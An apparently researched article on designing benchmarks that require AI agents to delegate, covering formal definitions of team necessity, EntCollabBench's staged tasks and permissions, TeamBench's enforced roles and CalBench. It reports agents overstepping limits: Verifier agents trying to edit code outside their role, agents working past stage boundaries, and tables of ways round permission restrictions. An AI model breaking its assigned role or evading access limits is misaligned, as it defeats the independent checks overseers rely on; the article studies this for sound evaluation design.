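# Designing benchmark tasks that require AI agents to delegate to one another

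## What does it mean for a task to require delegation?

A benchmark for AI agents is a fixed set of tasks with fixed rules for scoring them. An agent here is a language model that reads an instruction, then works in a loop of taking an action, reading the result and choosing the next action. Each agent has its own instructions, memory and tools. A tool call is a single action on an outside system, such as updating a record or sending an email. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that most benchmarks of office work give a single agent broad access to the tools. Some newer benchmarks divide the access among a team of agents, so that one agent has to pass part of the work to another.

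The harness is the software that runs a benchmark. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an evaluation harness, which hands out tasks, records the steps and grades the results, from an agent harness, which lets a model act as an agent. In a team benchmark, the two work so closely together that one word can cover both. The harness also sets each agent's permissions, meaning the tools and data it can use, and sends the instruction to one agent, called the starting agent.

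### A small example

Suppose a company runs two agents. The HR agent can read and edit employee files, and the customer-support agent can read and edit customer records. Neither can open the other's system. An account manager is leaving, and the HR agent is told to close the manager's file and get the successor's name onto the record of a customer, Northfield Foods. The successor's name is in the HR system.

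The HR agent uses ordinary tool calls to open the file, find the successor and close the file. It has no tool for editing customer records, but it does have one for sending requests to the customer-support agent. It sends a request that identifies the customer and gives the successor's name and the date of the change. The customer-support agent, which had no prior information about the matter, finds the record, edits it and reports back.

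The request is a delegation, meaning a call by which one agent hands a piece of work, with its context, to another. EntCollabBench, built by Yu and colleagues, has eleven agents, including an HR agent and a customer-support agent much like these. It divides tools into service tools, which act on business systems, and delegation tools, which pass work to another agent. A permission mapping lists which tools each agent can call. Because delegations go through their own tools, anyone can count them in the log.

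Delegation often means more than this. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines it to include transferring authority, responsibility and accountability as well as splitting up a task. That definition is sensible for agents working in a real company. The narrow sense is enough for designing a benchmark task, where all that matters is whether the work could have continued without calling another agent.

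### The definition

A task requires a team when the team can reach the goal but no single agent can do so with its own permissions and information. If the team didn't have to be able to reach the goal, every impossible task would qualify.

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MAWAM*, put the same idea into symbols. Their subject is robots that handle objects together, but the definition carries over. Each robot k in a team of N has a capability tuple E_k = (O_k, W_k, U_k): what it can observe, where it can reach, and what it can actuate, that is, grip, lift or move. The goal V is a condition that is either true or false at the end, for example that a pot stands at rest inside a cabinet. Feas(V; E) equals 1 if a single agent with capability E can achieve V alone, and 0 if it cannot. The task is "multi-agent-necessary" when

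Feas(V; E_k) = 0 for every k, and Feas(V; E_1 ∪ … ∪ E_N) = 1.

For office agents, information takes the place of cameras, and permissions take the place of reach and grip. In the example, V is true when the manager's file is closed and the Northfield record names the successor. The HR agent cannot achieve V alone because it has no tool for editing customer records. The customer-support agent cannot achieve it alone because it can't close the file or look up the successor's name. Together, the two agents have the information and permissions needed to achieve V.

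The words "for every k" exclude tasks that any one agent could complete alone, even if the starting agent could not. If the instruction in the example already contained the successor's name and concerned only the customer record, the HR agent would still have to delegate, because the harness sent the instruction to the wrong agent. But the customer-support agent could do the whole job alone. Only the choice of starting agent forces the delegation, so the task is not multi-agent-necessary in the sense of Tang and colleagues. It tests whether an agent can find the right colleague, which is a real skill but a smaller one than combining two agents' work.

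Read literally, the second half of the formula describes one imaginary agent with everybody's capabilities rather than a team. The difference may be slight for robots that share a table, and Tang and colleagues do require a scripted team to succeed in their checks. But it matters for agents that can only exchange messages. If the HR agent loses its delegation tool, the imaginary agent still reaches V while the actual team is stuck. A builder therefore has to meet a third requirement, which is that the agents have a channel that can carry what the other agent needs.

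An older definition comes from Zhang and Kambhampati's *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning* (2014). They call a problem k-agent solvable if some group of k agents from the team can solve it. A problem requires cooperation if the team can solve it but no single agent can, which means it is not 1-agent solvable. They also prove that deciding whether a solvable problem requires cooperation is PSPACE-complete, so no known method can decide this quickly for every problem.

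In their delivery examples, a truck cannot fly and a plane cannot drive to a house, so a parcel for a house in another city needs both. A parcel that stays within one city needs only the truck, although the team is the same. Giving agents different permissions therefore does not make every task a team task, so benchmark builders need to check each task separately.

### Necessity depends on who can use what

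Zhang and Kambhampati also describe a "super agent" that combines the capabilities of all the other agents. In the delivery world, it would be a truck that flies. They find that a super agent could solve most of the standard planning problems that otherwise require cooperation.

In the office example, changing the HR agent's permissions can remove the need to delegate. If it also has the customer-support agent's permissions, it can read the file and then edit the Northfield record itself. The goal and the records are the same, but one agent can now complete the task through a sequence of tool calls. So whether a task requires delegation depends on its access rules as well as its goal and records. Yu and colleagues write that certain EntCollabBench tasks cannot be reduced to one agent's sequential tool calls, but this can be true only while the permissions remain in place.

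There is a formal result behind this. Jiawei Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, consider teams in which every agent runs on the same underlying model and differs only in its instructions, its tools and its place in the workflow. A single model can imitate such a team by taking on the roles in turn within one conversation. Xu and colleagues show that it produces the same distribution over transcripts as the team under three conditions:

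- a tool always has the same effect for the same input;
- the choice of who acts next depends only on the visible history and the tool outputs;
- the model generates text deterministically, or the team and the imitator share the same random draws.

The proof is that at each step both arrangements give the same model the same text and question, so they get the same answer and begin the next step from the same state. In experiments, mainly with GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, the single agent matched the teams on coding, mathematics, question answering and planning tasks.

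The theorem assumes that the single agent has every role's tools and sees the whole history. It therefore does not show that delegation is pointless in EntCollabBench, where agents have separate permissions and separate memories. But it does imply that if all the agents are copies of one model, only the access rules prevent a single agent from completing the task alone.

Some tasks require more than one agent even when a single agent has everyone's combined capabilities. Zhang and Kambhampati give the example of two parcels that start in the same place and must go to different destinations down one-way roads. One truck cannot come back for the second parcel, whatever its equipment, so the job takes two trucks. The closest office equivalent is a rule that whoever requests a payment may not approve it, so that even an agent with both permissions needs a colleague to approve its requests.

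### Four reasons why one agent fails

A lone agent can fail for several reasons, and not all of them mean that the task requires a team. Tang and colleagues classify their seven tasks by why a single robot fails. They give the robot its partner's resources one component at a time, first the partner's views, then its reach, then its grippers and strength. The first addition that makes the task feasible for one robot identifies the reason for the failure. The robot lacks information in one task, reach in two and physical capability in four.

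In software, reach and grip both amount to permission. The capability tuple therefore covers two reasons an agent may need to delegate, missing permission and missing information. It does not cover having too little context or time, or lacking skill.

The example of the HR agent and the customer record is a case of missing permission. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested how reliably removing a tool makes a task impossible. They ran existing tasks with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, identified the tools that every successful run had used, and removed them. This produced 1,036 tasks that should have been impossible, and human checkers confirmed more than 94% of a sample of 283. The other cases are a reminder that a tool used in every observed run may still have a substitute that did not appear in any of them.

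Cheng and colleagues also found that several models gave correct answers without the tools, which they take as a sign that the models had overfitted to the datasets. Restricting a tool therefore does not guarantee delegation when the task asks only for an answer, because the agent may remember or guess it. Restrictions are more reliable when the task requires a change to a database, because an agent cannot edit the Northfield record by remembering or guessing what it should say.

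An agent that lacks information, by contrast, may have every tool it needs and still be unable to tell which action is right. In its reasoning tasks, *MASBench* (2026) splits the chain of evidence behind a question between two agents. Tang and colleagues use a physical version in which two robots stand 2.7 metres apart. Each robot sees three coloured blocks that the other cannot see, and each must pick up the block whose colour appears in both sets.

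Missing information forces an exchange only to the extent that the answer is hard to guess and hard to infer from what the agent can already see. Suppose n equally likely situations look identical to the agent, and each needs a different final action. The agent behaves the same way in all of them, so its chance of success is at most 1/n. With three blocks, a robot that ignores its partner still picks the right colour one time in three. If the answer is a successor's name drawn from 500 employees, the chance of guessing it is negligible.

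Too little context or time means that the agent could do each part but not all of it within its limits. The records may not fit into the amount of text that the model can take in at once, or the harness may allow too few steps. The game benchmark by Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorld*, shows how a step limit favours a team. Every agent gets one tool call per round, and the average limit is 38 rounds. Eight agents then have 304 calls between them, and a lone agent has 38. (The game also gives its players different skills and items, so the step limit is not the only obstacle.)

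Finally, an agent lacks skill when it has the tools, facts and time to do the work but does it badly. A model that writes poor code might get better results by delegating the coding to a model that writes better code.

Only missing permission and missing information still make delegation necessary when models get stronger. A stronger model chooses better among its permitted actions but gains no new ones. If no sequence of permitted calls ends in V, every agent fails, and if n situations look identical, the bound of 1/n holds however capable the agent is. Limits on skill and context, however, ease as models improve. Anthropic notes that language models went from 40% to more than 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, in a single year, so a task that needed a specialist at the start of such a year may not need one at the end.

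A limit on steps is a partial exception. If even the shortest solution takes 50 calls and the harness allows 38, no model can finish the task alone. But task designers rarely know the shortest solution, and a stronger model often finds a shorter one than they expected.

### Needing a team and doing better with one

None of this implies that teams do their work well. Zhang and Kambhampati observe that if one agent is enough, adding others affects only efficiency, such as how soon the task is finished. Tang and colleagues deliberately exclude tasks that a second robot merely speeds up, such as clearing a table in parallel.

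A task's difficulty does not show whether it requires delegation either. *MAC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sampled 50 tasks from each of three well-known agent benchmarks and examined how the parts of each task depended on one another. In GAIA and SWE-bench Verified, 98% of the sampled tasks were a single piece of work or mainly a series of steps, as were 74% in Terminal-Bench 2.0. These tasks are hard but involve little coordination. Chen and colleagues then built tasks whose branches do depend on one another, but without assigning roles to the agents. With GPT-6 Luna as the model, a single agent made more progress than three of the four team systems. Interdependent tasks are useful for studying how agents coordinate, but interdependence alone does not make a second agent necessary.

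Dividing a task between agents can also make the result worse. *CooperBench* (2026) found that two coding agents assigned one feature each did worse than one agent assigned both. A team's performance doesn't show whether the task required a team, since a team can work poorly on a task that needs one or quickly on a task that a single agent could do alone.

Builders want delegation to be necessary, even though necessity doesn't measure quality, because otherwise agents can pass without any teamwork. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, studied this problem in Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players make soup. In layouts where cooperation is optional, one player can do all the cooking while the other stands idle, and they may score about as well as a pair that passes onions back and forth. Earlier work had taken high scores as evidence of cooperation. Biswas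 and colleagues counted how often one player's action set up the other's and found that this was consistently rare, even in teams with state-of-the-art agents.

Using the two company agents removes that ambiguity. If the manager's file is closed and the Northfield record names the right successor, one agent must have passed the name to the other, because the name could not have reached the record any other way.

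## How is a task divided into stages, each with its own starting agent and answer key?

EntCollabBench extends the arrangement of the HR agent and the customer-support agent to a whole simulated company. For every workflow task, Yu and colleagues write a reference trajectory, an ordered list of the correct steps. In longer tasks, they divide this list into stages, called subtasks. Each stage has its own instruction, starting agent, and answer key. The answer key, called a ground-truth fragment, consists of the reference steps that belong to that stage.

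### The company and its records

The company's eleven agents belong to six departments. IT has a service desk agent and a change engineer, and engineering has a developer and a tester. Shared services has a knowledge base specialist, which maintains help articles, and a collaboration specialist, which sends emails and arranges meetings. HR and customer service have one agent each. The approval centre has three, for finance, legal and procurement.

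The eight agents outside the approval centre can all use email, a calendar, team chat and shared files. Most can also use their own department's system, such as the one for IT tickets or HR cases. The knowledge base specialist can work in the IT, HR and customer-service systems, mainly to edit articles. The approval agents read documents and return decisions but do not change business records.

The tools and the seed database (the records that exist before a task begins) draw on *ENTERPRISEOPS-GYM* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), an earlier benchmark that simulates an office with 512 tools and 164 database tables. Its annotators wrote 1,150 tasks and carried out each one by hand to record a correct sequence of tool calls. Yu and colleagues instead generate their workflow tasks from templates, which makes it easy to produce many variants, though variants of the same template share much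 the same underlying sequence.

### From a template to a reference trajectory

Yu and colleagues use 20 templates, one for each type of business situation. Each template is a Python function that produces an instruction and a list of tool calls. They combine every template with five triggers, which supply the reason for the work, and five governance rules, which add a constraint such as a deadline. One pass yields up to 20 × 5 × 5 = 500 drafts, and they then remove duplicates and filter for quality.

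In the template for setting up a new employee, the trigger might be a dashboard alert, an audit finding or a request from the hiring mailbox. The governance rule might require the finance controller to approve anything above $3,200. The function picks a job, a department and an office from fixed lists and puts the same values into the instruction and the tool calls. The calls look up the job opening, list existing HR cases, create or update a case, open an IT incident for the equipment and accounts, create a chat group and send a message. GPT-5.5 then rewrites the instruction to read like a request from someone in the company.

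Each step in the finished reference trajectory has four parts:

step = (agent, server, tool, arguments)

The server is the program that gives access to one business system. When the next step belongs to another department, the builders add the delegation to the trajectory as its own step, using a tool with a name like `ask_it_service_desk_l1_by_http`. The answer key therefore contains both the delegation and the change that should follow from it.

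The builders check the arguments against the seed database so that no step refers to a nonexistent record. Because the instruction and the tool calls come from the same values, a program can also check that every argument is recoverable from the instruction. If the instruction already contains every value, the starting agent rarely needs information from another agent. These workflow tasks therefore require delegation far more because the starting agent lacks permission than because it lacks information.

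After the rewriting, an instruction may no longer contain the exact arguments. In one printed task, the instruction asks for an event on "Alice's primary calendar", while the correct argument is the identifier alice-primary. The printed instruction does not include this identifier, though an agent may be able to find it by looking through the calendars. GPT-5.4 tried Alice's email address, received an error and carried on without creating the event.

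### Cutting the trajectory

The dataset has 300 tasks:

| | One instruction | Several stages |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow | 160 | 40 |
| Approval | 80 | 20 |

Each of the 40 staged workflows has three stages, 120 in all. The builders divide the workflows by phase. In record establishment, agents create or update the record that the rest of the work is about. In technical resolution, specialists make the changes needed to deal with the problem. In coordination and closure, agents send emails, arrange meetings and update related articles or cases.

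For each phase, the builders choose a starting agent, write an instruction that takes the earlier results as given, and copy out the steps that belong to that phase. If τ* is the full reference trajectory and u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the stages, the fragments joined in order give back the whole:

τ* = τ*|u₁ + τ*|u₂ + τ*|u₃

A fragment can contain steps by several agents, since the starting agent may have to call on others to finish its stage. Each step includes an agent's name, so the scoring software can divide a fragment further into the steps expected of each agent.

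At run time, the harness creates a private copy of the databases and sends the first instruction to the first starting agent. That agent works and delegates until it returns. The harness records what changed in the databases during the stage, then sends the next instruction to the next starting agent. If one stage fails, every later stage counts as failed. When the task ends, the harness deletes the databases so that the next task begins from clean records.

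### A three-stage task

Yu and colleagues summarize one staged task, in which the company aligns its HR and IT procedures. The last column of this table lists the steps each fragment must contain for the summary to be accurate.

| Stage | Starting agent | Its own actions | Scripted delegation | Ground-truth fragment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Knowledge base specialist | Set HR article 2, "New Hire Orientation", to published and internal, with user 39 as owner. Email three colleagues. | Ask the IT service desk to continue. | Article update, email, call to the IT service desk |
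| 2 | IT service desk | Set incident INC_057 to in progress, assign it to USER_022 in GROUP_002 and add notes. | Ask the HR specialist to continue. | Incident update, call to the HR specialist |
| 3 | HR specialist | Set HR case HRC0000757 to work in progress, assign it to Helen Zhou and update its notes. Create a checklist task under it. | Ask the customer-support agent to continue. | HR case update, new checklist task, call to customer support, and customer support's update of case 27 |

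The update to customer case 27 sets the case to high priority and in progress, assigns it to user 795, and records a customer request as the reason for escalation. This update belongs to the fragment for stage 3, although that stage's starting agent cannot make it.

The task fits the three phases loosely, because its email goes out in stage 1, while most of the email work in the other printed examples comes at the end. The phases make more sense as a way to divide up the list than as a description of how companies work.

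### Who carries the work from one stage to the next?

Stage 1 ends when the knowledge base specialist asks the IT service desk to continue the workflow. The harness then sends the IT service desk the instruction for stage 2, including the incident number, the new status and the assignee. The answer key includes the delegation, but the IT service desk would learn what to do even if the knowledge base specialist had never called it. The same thing happens between stages 2 and 3.

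Customer case 27 is different because no stage begins with the customer-support agent. The HR specialist cannot open customer records, and the harness does not send the request on its behalf. If the HR specialist does not delegate, or leaves out the case details, no agent updates the case.

A task with one instruction can be a harder test of delegation than a task with three, because the starting agent has to handle every detail at once. In one printed example, a single long instruction covers incident INC_051, a help article, an HR case, an email and a meeting. The starting agent has to update the incident and then send the right details to the knowledge base specialist, the HR specialist and the collaboration specialist. If it leaves out the owner of the article or the time of the meeting, no later instruction will supply the missing detail.

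The instructions also make it easier to choose the right colleague. Yu and colleagues describe routing as implicit, meaning that an agent has to work out whom to call, but many of the printed instructions identify the agent to call. In the one about INC_051, the starting agent is to ask "the knowledge base maintenance specialist", then "the HR service specialist" and finally the collaboration specialist. The new-employee instruction is a little less direct because the case is to be routed to the IT service desk, but that is also the title of an agent. An agent following these instructions must still pick the correct tool, send enough context and delegate at the right moment, but it doesn't have to infer the responsible department from a description of the work.

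### Do the later stages need the earlier ones?

The routing task also shows how loosely stages can be connected. The incident, HR case and customer case all exist in the seed database. Judging by the summary, no stage needs an identifier or file that an earlier stage created. Someone could run stage 3 on a fresh database and probably get the right HR case, checklist task and customer case. Stage 3 depends on stage 1 mostly because of the rule that a failed stage fails everything after it.

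Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, directly test whether a later task depends on an earlier one. They build chains of up to 20 tasks for a single agent that calls web services. Where a chain is meant to contain such a dependence, they run the reference solution for the last task alone from the initial state. It must fail, because success would mean the earlier work was unnecessary. They create the dependence by having an early step produce an identifier that did not exist before and that a later step can need. They also replay the full reference solution, which must pass, to confirm that the chain is solvable.

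Another way to connect stages is to leave a fact out of the later instruction. *HospitalBench* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) does this with simulated robots. Each hospital chore has five scored stages in one continuous scene, with fixed instructions. In one chore, a card in the first picture shows which forceps the surgeon wants to keep, and in stage 2 the robot has to take the other pair. The harness does not send the picture again, so the model knows which pair to take only if it wrote the fact down when it saw the card. Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra made six runs on this chore. Three failed at stage 2, two of them by taking the forceps named on the card.

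In HospitalBench, a single model carries the fact from one stage to the next, but a team benchmark could use the same method. Stage 1 of an office task could create a new incident, and the instruction for stage 2 could leave out its number. The second starting agent would then have to get the number from the first or search for it in records it can read. To make the second agent ask the first, the builder would also have to block that search.

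EntCollabBench gives complete instructions at each stage, which makes the instructions reproducible but weakens the test of what agents pass from one stage to the next. Two models that reach stage 2 receive exactly the same request, however well or badly their agents communicated in stage 1. If the request depended on what an earlier agent passed on, a poor message could make stage 2 impossible, and the stage would no longer test the second agent under the same conditions.

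### When agents work past the boundary

The scripted delegations at the ends of stages cause another difficulty because "Continue the workflow" does not specify where the receiving agent should stop. The IT service desk may do its own part and then ask HR to continue, setting off a chain that reaches customer support before the harness has begun stage 2. Such a chain is three delegations deep, the most the harness allows.

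Yu and colleagues describe something like this in a run of the routing task with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They report that the first stage alone activated four agents, with 65 log events from the knowledge base specialist, 89 from the IT service desk, 54 from customer support and 31 from HR. The fragment for that stage requires only an article update, an email and one call to the IT service desk. The run passed, but it used about 8.9 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), including 6.8 million used by the customer-support agent.

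The four counts add up to 239, the total that Yu and colleagues give for the whole task. If both labels are right, stages 2 and 3 added nothing to the log. But the four counts may cover all three stages, since some of the quoted messages refer to changes that the summary places in stage 3. The example shows that an open-ended request can activate many agents, but it is weaker evidence about when each agent acted.

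Early work matters because the answer key is tied to a stage. Suppose the IT service desk sets INC_057 to in progress during stage 1. When stage 2 begins, the incident already has the right status, so the agent can either repeat the update or notice that the work is complete and skip it. Either way, the harness finds no change to the incident during stage 2, and if the agent skips the update, the log also lacks the expected step. A strict comparison with the fragment could fail a team whose records are all correct.

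Repeating work can also cause failures. In some engineering tasks, a developer agent created a checklist file itself and then delegated the same step to the tester. The tester failed because the file already existed.

One remedy is to give each delegation a clear end point, for instance by asking the IT service desk to confirm receipt and wait. Another is to score a stage by what remains to be done when it begins. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) does this for a model that takes over a partly finished task. It counts some requirements as already satisfied and checks whether the model's next actions meet those that still apply, within the limits set by earlier decisions.

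### Approval tasks

Approval tasks don't change the business databases, so they need another kind of answer key. Yu and colleagues extract 290 rules from written company policies, such as the public handbook of the software company GitLab. Each rule has conditions, a decision and a quotation from its source, and the researchers discard any rule whose quotation does not appear word for word in that source.

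A rule applies when all its conditions are true. For example, one legal rule applies when a customer declines the normal trial and asks for an evaluation agreement. Its default decision is that a sales manager must approve the request first. If the file contains that manager's approval, the decision changes to "approve".

To make a task, the builders first choose the rules and then build a case from them. In one example, they choose the legal rule about evaluation agreements and a procurement rule about background checks for returning contractors. The procurement rule covers people who come back within 90 days, so they set the worker's gap to exactly 90 days. They then add rules that nearly apply, such as one for staff from an outside agency, when the worker in the case has a different type of contract. Finally, they write the application form, the background-check report and the manager's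 approval.

A program applies the rules to the case and produces the answers, so no person or model has to decide what is correct. Legal should approve and cite the first rule, procurement should approve and cite the second, and finance should find that none of its rules apply. The design loses some realism, because few companies would put a customer's evaluation agreement and a contractor's background check into one application.

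In these tasks, the starting agent often only passes requests to other agents. In one three-stage case, the tester receives the first instruction and asks procurement to review a contractor. The change engineer receives the other two. In the second stage, it asks finance and procurement to check the documents for an IT purchase, and in the third, it asks legal and procurement to look for prohibited payments. The instructions name the approval agents, and the third limits what the change engineer passes on to the case details and file locations.

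The stages share a case identifier, and the later ones include the earlier decisions. Yu and colleagues include these to test whether a legal agent reaches its own decision from the rules and documents, as it should, even when it can see that procurement has already approved. In a workflow task, by contrast, agents are supposed to build on shared records, as when an IT agent builds on the article that its colleague has just updated.

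That makes the rule about failed stages harder to justify here. If an IT agent never creates the incident, later work on that incident may make no sense. But a wrong answer from procurement in stage 1 doesn't stop legal from judging stage 3 correctly, since each decision is supposed to be independent. Counting stage 3 as failed anyway discards evidence about the ability the shared case was meant to test.

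### How the split changes what a task measures

Splitting a task also changes how hard it is. *ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 347 chains of two to four desktop tasks. A single agent received each chain twice, once with all the tasks in one instruction and once with the tasks revealed one at a time. Both versions allowed the same total number of steps, but in the second the agent could not carry unused steps over from one task to another.

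| Model | Chains completed, one instruction | Chains completed, one task at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 31% |
| Opus 4.7 | 11% | 17% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 2% |

Three of these four models, all since overtaken, did clearly better when given one task at a time. Part of the gain may come from the scoring, because the staged version scores each task as soon as it ends and so misses any damage done by a later task, while the other version is scored only at the end. Still, the harness clearly helps by dividing the job and presenting the parts in order, which an agent given the whole job has to do for itself.

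The types of failure changed too. With one instruction, 72% of the failures that Siu and colleagues examined were near misses, such as a file with a wrong value. With separate instructions, that share fell to 47%, while the share in which agents gave up almost immediately on a later task rose from 1% to 15%. So a staged benchmark measures a somewhat different ability from an unstaged one, even when the underlying work is identical.

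Malay and colleagues found that agent systems could perform worse when they divided office tasks into subtasks themselves, because each step depended closely on the one before. ChainWorld joined tasks that were already complete on their own, so the boundaries between stages were natural. A builder who cuts a reference trajectory into three has to find similar boundaries or include in each new instruction the information that stage needs from earlier ones.

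Separate instructions have the practical advantage of keeping each request with its answer key. In APIFlow-Bench, each long chain has only one short instruction. Wan and colleagues tested 19 models in July 2026, and 18 of the 226 chains were not passed by any model. In all 18, the scoring software checked intermediate steps that the instruction did not mention. The chains were solvable, and Wan and colleagues leave open whether the missing details or the difficulty caused the failures. Writing an instruction for every stage makes such gaps easier to avoid and to find.

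Stages also show where a workflow fails. In one EntCollabBench task, GPT-5.4 misread "the former" in the first instruction and searched for an employee called "Former Former". It found nobody and stopped, and the harness skipped the other two stages. With a single score for the whole task, that error would look the same as a missed email at the end.

However, the record doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 could have completed stages 2 and 3. Stage 2 required updating an existing customer case, which the customer-support agent could perhaps have done without the missing incident. Wan and colleagues avoid this gap by also releasing each part of a chain as a separate task. Their models passed 93% of the separate tasks and 74% of the chains of 20, excluding chains that no model passed.

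Comparing the two sets of results tests a common assumption about long tasks, that each part fails independently. If that were true, and each part i had a pass rate of pᵢ on its own, the pass rate for a whole chain would be p₁ × p₂ × … × p₂₀. For these models that product is about 41%, far below the 74% they achieved. One reason is that the scoring of a chain skips some intermediate steps. Another is that a model that does well on the early parts of a chain tends to do well on the later ones.

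Jena and colleagues plan a similar check for HospitalBench. When the model used to tune the chores fails a stage, they will run that stage alone and give the model any facts it should have carried over from earlier stages. If it then passes, the original failure came from something earlier in the run or from what the model failed to remember. The same check on EntCollabBench would start the customer-support agent on a fresh database with the instruction for stage 2, to test whether it could have updated the case that GPT-5.4's team never reached.

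## What stops one agent from doing the whole task?

Something in the software or the task has to stop an agent from doing a colleague's part itself, because stages, starting agents and answer keys do not. In EntCollabBench, each agent lacks most of the other departments' tools. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides a software task among three roles, only one of which can edit the code. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a private calendar and has groups of agents schedule meetings. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) gives two agents maps of the same maze, each with about half the cells hidden.

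| Benchmark | What an agent lacks | What enforces the limit | A way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntCollabBench | Other departments' tools | Tool lists and identity tokens | Tools that two roles share |
| TeamBench | The specification, write access or the final verdict, depending on its role | Separate containers | Guessing a requirement, or remembering a public bug fix |
| CalBench | Sight of other calendars and the power to edit them | The harness | Hearing about a calendar from a third agent |
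| Maze task | About half the map | The harness, which sends each agent one copy | Guessing that hidden cells are open |

### Withholding tools

Yu and colleagues describe their simulated company with four symbols, (A, T, π, D). A is the set of eleven agents and T is the set of all tools. The permission mapping π gives each agent its tools, and the delegation mapping D gives each agent the colleagues it can call:

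π : A → 2^T  and  D : A → 2^A

The notation 2^T means the collection of all subsets of T. For an agent a, π(a) is therefore one particular set of tools, and D(a) is one particular set of agents. The two mappings have to fit together. If b is in D(a), then a must have the tool for delegating to b, which gives the condition

{ t_b : b ∈ D(a) } ⊆ π(a),

where t_b is the tool for calling agent b. Whenever an agent takes a step, the tool it uses must belong to its own set π(a).

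In the Northfield example, the tool for editing customer records is outside π(HR), but the customer-support agent is in D(HR), so the HR agent can ask it to edit a record. If the builder removed that agent from D(HR), the HR agent would have to send its request through a third agent.

Two mechanisms enforce the permissions. The harness shows each agent only its own tools, which is usually enough. But a model can still write a call to a tool it wasn't shown, especially when tool names follow an obvious pattern. So each agent also has its own identity token for each business system, and the server rejects any call without a valid token. The harness attaches the tokens automatically, so agents don't need to handle or share them.

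Each agent also runs as a separate service with its own memory. When the HR agent delegates, the customer-support agent receives the request and whatever context the HR agent included, but not the rest of the HR agent's conversation.

These limits are especially important because the prompts instruct the eight agents outside the approval centre to complete work independently where possible and to delegate only what falls outside their responsibilities. An agent that has the right tool should therefore use it rather than delegate. Some roles share tools, which affects how many delegations a task forces.

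The approval agents, which only read documents, have a looser restriction. Their prompt tells them not to open case files other than those named in the request. An agent that ignored this instruction might see evidence meant for a colleague.

### Withholding parts of the job

A TeamBench task has a full specification, a short brief and a workspace of code. The three roles have different access to them:

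- The Planner reads the specification and the brief. It cannot open the workspace or run commands.
- The Executor reads the brief, edits the workspace, runs commands and writes test logs. It cannot open the specification.
- The Verifier reads the specification, the code and the test logs, and it alone writes the final verdict. It cannot edit the code or run tests.

All three roles can read and write messages in a common folder, but no single role can read the full requirements, change the code and also certify the result.

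Kim and colleagues run each role in its own container, an isolated environment with its own file system. Each container includes only the folders that its role can use. This matters most for the Executor, which has a command line and could search for the specification if the file were in its container.

The Executor needs information from another agent, but not necessarily from the Planner. The Verifier can also read the specification and send messages, so it could tell the Executor about a missed requirement. A team might therefore succeed even if its Planner contributed nothing.

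Withholding a file from the Executor also achieves little if the Executor can work out its contents. Kim and colleagues wrote 161 task templates in which critical constraints appear only in the specification, not in the brief or the workspace. In one, a project in three programming languages fails to build because its tools expect different file layouts. The workspace contains three plausible layouts, and only the specification identifies the right one.

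Another 650 of the 851 templates come from bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a GitHub issue typically contains enough information for a single agent to proceed, which makes the Planner redundant. For eleven hand-picked bugs, they put the full issue discussion in the specification and limited the brief to the symptom that users saw. This hides the discussion, but a good programmer can often find a bug from its symptom and the code. Kim and colleagues present all 851 templates as containing information that the workspace does not reveal, but the evidence for this is much stronger for the 161 they wrote themselves.

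Some tasks also test other abilities. In "discovery" tasks, for example, the Executor has to find problems in data or software interfaces by exploring. That may be difficult, but not because a colleague has the answer.

### Enforcing roles with software or with prompts

Many systems assign roles only through prompts. One copy of a model is told to plan, another to write code and a third to review it, but nothing stops the reviewer from rewriting the code. Kim and colleagues put the benchmark MultiAgentBench and the software-writing system ChatDev in this category.

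They tested how much enforcement matters on 25 tasks, using models from three families. In the prompt-only condition, the roles shared their tools and message history. In the enforced condition, each role had its own. A third condition kept the tools separate but shared the history. With two versions of each task, this made 25 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 450 planned runs, of which 400 were valid. The main comparison was between the first two conditions:

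| | Prompt only | Enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid runs | 150 | 148 |
| Pass rate | 42.7% | 40.5% |
| Verifier attempts to edit code | 256 | 72 |
| Times the Executor made plans | 261 | 416 |
| Average share of turns that broke a role rule | 6.4% | 6.2% |

Pass rates were statistically indistinguishable whether the restrictions were enforced or only stated in a prompt. The 95% confidence intervals extend about eight points on either side, so the study could have missed a modest difference. But Verifiers tried to edit code 3.6 times as often when the restrictions were only stated in a prompt. When the restrictions were enforced, the attempts they still made could not succeed.

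In the last two rows, however, enforcement barely changed the overall share of turns that broke a role rule, and the planned test of compliance was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The Executor also made plans more often, which software cannot prevent in the way it can remove write access. One likely reason for the increase is that an Executor with only a brief has to work out more for itself.

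These results make it hard to interpret a pass on a benchmark that assigns roles only by prompt. If the Verifier rewrites the code and then approves it, no agent has independently checked the final code, even though the team has three named roles. The final score doesn't show whether an independent check took place. A builder who relies on prompts can still compare how often teams finish the task, but has to examine the logs before concluding that the agents depended on one another.

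Agents with prompt-only roles could blur those roles, which gave them more freedom, but they passed about as often as agents with enforced roles. The study therefore does not suggest that prompt-only roles inflate scores. Enforcement mainly changed what a pass showed about delegation.

### Splitting the information

In the main CalBench experiments, five agents each manage a calendar with 16 slots. Five meetings arrive one after another, and each involves three of the agents. A slot may be free or contain an earlier meeting, an errand the agent can move for a penalty, or a commitment it cannot move. To schedule a meeting, all three participants must put it in the same slot.

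Each agent can see and edit only its own calendar. The agents exchange messages, then each submits its own changes. A single agent therefore lacks both the information and the permission to do the whole task. Even if it learned everyone's availability and chose a good slot, it could not book the meeting for the others.

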